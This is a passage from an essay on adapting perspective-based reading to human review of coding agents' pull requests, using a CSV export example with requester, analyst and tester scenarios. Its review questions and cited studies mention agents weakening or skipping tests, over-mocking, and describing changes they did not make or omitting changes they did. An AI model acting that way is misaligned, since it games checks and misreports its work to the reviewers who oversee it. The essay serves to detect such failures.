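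Some reviewers also use the prompt as a document. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed Python code. People had written all of the code, but labels attributed some passages to a language model and included the supposed prompt. Fourteen participants used the prompts, either as requirements to check the code against or as documentation.

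The agent's trajectory may help explain an omission. Estes and colleagues propose extracting short facts from it, such as which files the agent read but didn't change, which search results it never opened, and which checks it ran after its last edit. In the example, the extract might show that the agent's search found the PDF functions for both reports but the agent opened only the one for sales. Estes and colleagues haven't yet tested such extracts with reviewers, but they cite a study by Guo and colleagues in which the full trajectory did not give the best trade-off between catching incorrect changes and rejecting correct ones. A short extract may therefore be more useful than the full trajectory.

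### Choosing the perspectives

Laitenberger and colleagues suggest starting with roles in the development process: the people who produce the preceding and following documents, the tester, and the maintainer. Users and experts in the field may also be suitable. Laitenberger and Atkinson chose the word "stakeholder" over "customer" to include the people who create something as well as those who receive it.

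For an agent's pull request, the preceding document is the prompt, so the person who wrote it is an obvious stakeholder. The rewritten scenarios therefore cover a code analyst, a tester and a requester. Before opening the diff, the requester lists what should exist. The reader who plays this role need not have written the prompt.

Laitenberger and colleagues would have added a maintainer first. The requester seems a better choice here because omissions are hard to see in a diff, but a team with mostly maintainability problems might choose the maintainer. In this set, the analyst checks for duplicated code, which is one of the maintainer's concerns. That fits the broader aim of Laitenberger and Atkinson, who wanted inspections to cover any flaw that keeps software from meeting its quality requirements, not just incorrect behaviour.

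### Deciding what each reader needs

In the third step, the scenario writer may interview stakeholders about the information they need. The finance team would probably mention customer numbers. But teams write scenarios to reuse on many changes, so they are unlikely to interview the users of each new feature.

Laitenberger and Atkinson add that readers should create only documents that nobody would otherwise create. If a reader needs test cases that someone else would write later anyway, the reader should arrange to get them earlier. This is easy with a coding agent, because the tester can decide which cases matter and have an agent write and run the tests. Nobody else would write the list of requirements, so the requester has to write it.

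Laitenberger and Atkinson use a table to assign documents to perspectives. For the CSV export, it might look like this:

| Document | Requester | Code analyst | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and later corrections | Reads first | Not needed | Uses for expected results |
| PDF export and its tests | Lists what it does | Compares with the new functions | Uses for expected results |
| Diff | Opens after writing the list | Describes each function | Examines the tests |
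| Agent's description | Checks each claim | Reads after describing the code | Not needed |
| Extract from the trajectory | Reads last | Not needed | Sees which checks the agent ran |

The requester starts by following the PDF export from the button to the finished file, and writes down everything it does along the way. The result is a list of reconstructed requirements:

| | The CSV export should... | Source | Status |
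|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | have a button on the reports page | Prompt | Firm |
| 2 | work for both the sales and stock reports | PDF export | Firm |
| 3 | refuse users who lack permission to export | PDF export | Firm |
| 4 | make an entry in the audit log | PDF export | Firm |
| 5 | include the first and last days of the period | Tests of the PDF export | Firm |
| 6 | produce a file with only headings if the report is empty | PDF export, which prints headings and "No data" | Guess |
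| 7 | have the same columns as the PDF | PDF export | Guess |
| 8 | stop at 500 rows | PDF export | Guess |
| 9 | have tests that open a real file | Tests of the PDF export | Firm |

The requester has left out the company logo and the page numbers, which make no sense in a CSV file. The prompt doesn't specify which of the PDF's features the agent should copy, so the requester has to guess. Two of these guesses are wrong. The finance team needs a column that the PDF doesn't have, and other users want CSV files because the PDF stops at 500 rows.

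### Writing the instructions and questions

The instructions should be detailed enough to follow step by step, and they should make the reader write down what they extract or mark it with a coloured pen. Just telling people that a model wrote the code may not have the same effect. In the experiment by Khojah and colleagues, participants looked longer at code labelled as written by a model, up to 60% longer when it was complex, but their eye movements gave no sign that they were reading it more thoroughly.

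Laitenberger and colleagues recommend basing the questions on data about the defects typical of the team's environment. Published data on agents' rejected work is a poor substitute. In the sample for *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, 67.9% of the rejected pull requests had no clear reviewer feedback, so it is hard to tell what was wrong with most of them.

Published studies can still suggest what to ask about. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) has a category for fixes that solve part of a problem but leave key functionality incomplete. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) attributes 15.3% of 326 unmerged fixes to incorrect or incomplete work. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) covers more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 and reports that agents were more likely than other authors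 to add mocks to tests. A team's own record of defects that got through review would be a better guide to how much attention each problem deserves.

The three scenarios below use general terms so that a team could reuse them for other changes.

### The requester's scenario

Assume you asked for this change and will have to answer to the people who use it. You want to know whether anything is missing.

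The reviewer first reads the prompt and any later corrections, then finds the existing feature that most resembles the new one and follows it from start to finish. They list what it does, including anything that users can't see, and decide which items the new feature also needs. They write the source of each requirement beside it and mark the guesses. Only then do they open the diff and note which lines meet each requirement.

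1. Which requirements have no code beside them?
2. Which claims in the agent's description have no code behind them?
3. Which guesses could change your decision, and who could settle them?

### The code analyst's scenario

If you had to explain this code to a colleague who will maintain it, you would want to know what it really does and how it fits into the project.

The reviewer lists the functions that the agent added or changed, and the existing functions that call them, then draws a call graph. Starting with the functions that call no others, the reviewer writes down what each one does, ignoring the comments and the agent's description. For every new function, the reviewer searches the project for the existing function most like it, writes its name next to the new one, and notes the differences.

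1. Does each function do what its name, its comments and the agent's description would lead you to expect?
2. What does the existing function do that the new one doesn't?
3. Could the agent have used the existing function?
4. Do the functions that call the changed code still get what they need?

### The tester's scenario

Assume that you have to demonstrate that the change works. You want evidence from running the real code.

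The reviewer writes down an ordinary case, an empty one, the first and last values of any range, and a user who lacks permission, along with the expected result for each and its source. The reviewer has an agent write and run tests for any cases the existing tests don't cover, and personally looks at the output. The reviewer then goes through the tests in the diff and writes down which real code each one runs.

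1. Which cases give the wrong result?
2. Which tests would still pass if the new code did nothing?
3. Has the agent removed, skipped or weakened any existing tests?
4. For which cases can't you say what the right result would be?

### Which defects each scenario could expose

The numbers in the table refer to the questions in each scenario. An asterisk marks a question in the original Bosch scenarios that exposes the defect only if the reader treats the PDF export as the specification.

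| Defect | Original scenarios | Rewritten scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No permission check | Analyst 2* | Requester 1, analyst 2, tester 1 |
| 2. No audit entry | Analyst 2* | Requester 1, analyst 2 |
| 3. Crash on an empty report | Tester 3 | Requester 1, tester 1 |
| 4. Stock report left out | Analyst 2* | Requester 1 |
| 5. Tests that check only a mock | None | Requester 1, tester 2 |
| 6. No customer numbers | None | None |
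| 7. Last day left out | Tester 2 | Analyst 2, tester 1 |
| 8. Duplicated function | None | Analyst 3 |

A reviewer with only the prompt and the diff could use the original scenarios to find two of the eight defects, because neither takes a specification to recognise. A tester who tries the loop with no rows would discover the crash, and one who tries a sale on the last day of the period would see that the sale is missing.

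The original analyst could also find the missing permission check, audit entry and stock report by treating the PDF export as the specification. That takes one extra sentence in the instructions. This favours the transfer position, because for three of the six omissions, choosing a better reference document matters more than rewriting the scenario. The new questions add the weak tests and the duplicated function, bringing the total to seven.

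Of the rewritten scenarios, only the requester's leads directly to the missing stock report. The analyst starts from functions in the diff and looks for their existing counterparts. The agent wrote no function for exporting stock data, so the analyst has no reason to look at the stock report's PDF function.

No scenario exposes the missing customer numbers, because the finance team's need for them isn't in the prompt, the repository or the trajectory. The requester's third question could still help, since a reader who is unsure about the columns might ask the finance team, but one who feels confident that the columns should match the PDF won't.

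The table shows which defects a careful reader would have the information to find, but it doesn't measure how often real readers would find them. For a team with one reviewer, the requester's scenario seems the best place to start, because its first question covers five of the eight defects. An agent could then write and run the tester's cases.

### How the procedure goes wrong

Suppose the requester asks for the CSV export to have the same 500-row limit as the PDF export. A human author who knows why people want CSV files would probably object, but a coding agent may simply add the limit, and the team might not notice the mistake until users ask why their files are incomplete. A team can catch invented requirements earlier by having someone check a few of the guesses on each list. If many are wrong, readers are copying too much from existing features.

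A wrong requirement can also make a defect look correct. With the requirement "the same columns as the PDF", the requester would mark the CSV file's columns as complete even though the file has no customer numbers. A complaint about something the list records as done is the sign of this failure.

False alarms can come from correct requirements too. For example, the application might already check permissions before it calls any download function, and the check in the PDF export might be left over from an older version. The analyst would then report that the CSV export lacks a check, even though it doesn't need one.

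A human author can identify false alarms by rejecting comments with a good reason. An agent may comply with a mistaken comment, so counting the comments that lead to changes can make the review look more accurate than it is. A better test is to apply the scenarios to an old change that has worked for years, such as the PDF export. Most of the problems readers report there are likely to be false alarms, although old code can contain undiscovered defects.

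False alarms may be more common if a model plays the requester, because the requester mostly compares code with a written description of the task. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* reports overcorrection when models made that comparison.

The questions can also become outdated as models change or when a team switches agents. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, 74% of the mismatches between descriptions and code in GitHub Copilot's pull requests were claims about changes that weren't in the code. With Cursor, the most common mismatch, at 52.8%, was a description that left out significant changes. A team that switched from Copilot to Cursor might need to spend less time checking the agent's claims and more time looking for changes it didn't mention.

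A question is probably out of date if reviewers stop finding defects with it while other kinds of defects get through review. To notice this, a team has to record which question led to each finding. Laitenberger and colleagues considered asking readers to link each defect to a step in the procedure, but decided against it because the extra work might have distorted their measurements of effort. A team that isn't running an experiment has less reason to worry about that.

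Readers may also stop finding defects with a question because they have started to ignore it. The team can check by giving them a practice pull request with a planted defect that the question should help them find. If they find it, the question still works and that kind of defect has probably become rare.

The last failure is skipping the building step, which is most tempting when people are busy. Laitenberger and colleagues mention a suggestion that people under time pressure go back to familiar techniques, but their experiment had no time limit, so it didn't test this. Even among the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without looking closely.

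Collecting what readers have built, as the researchers did at Bosch, is a less reliable check now that a reader can have a model write the list of requirements in seconds. A list that a reader or a model based on the diff is usually recognizable because it follows the order of the code, contains no guesses, and has no unmet requirements. For the CSV export, such a list might include "the sales report has a CSV button" but not mention the stock report.
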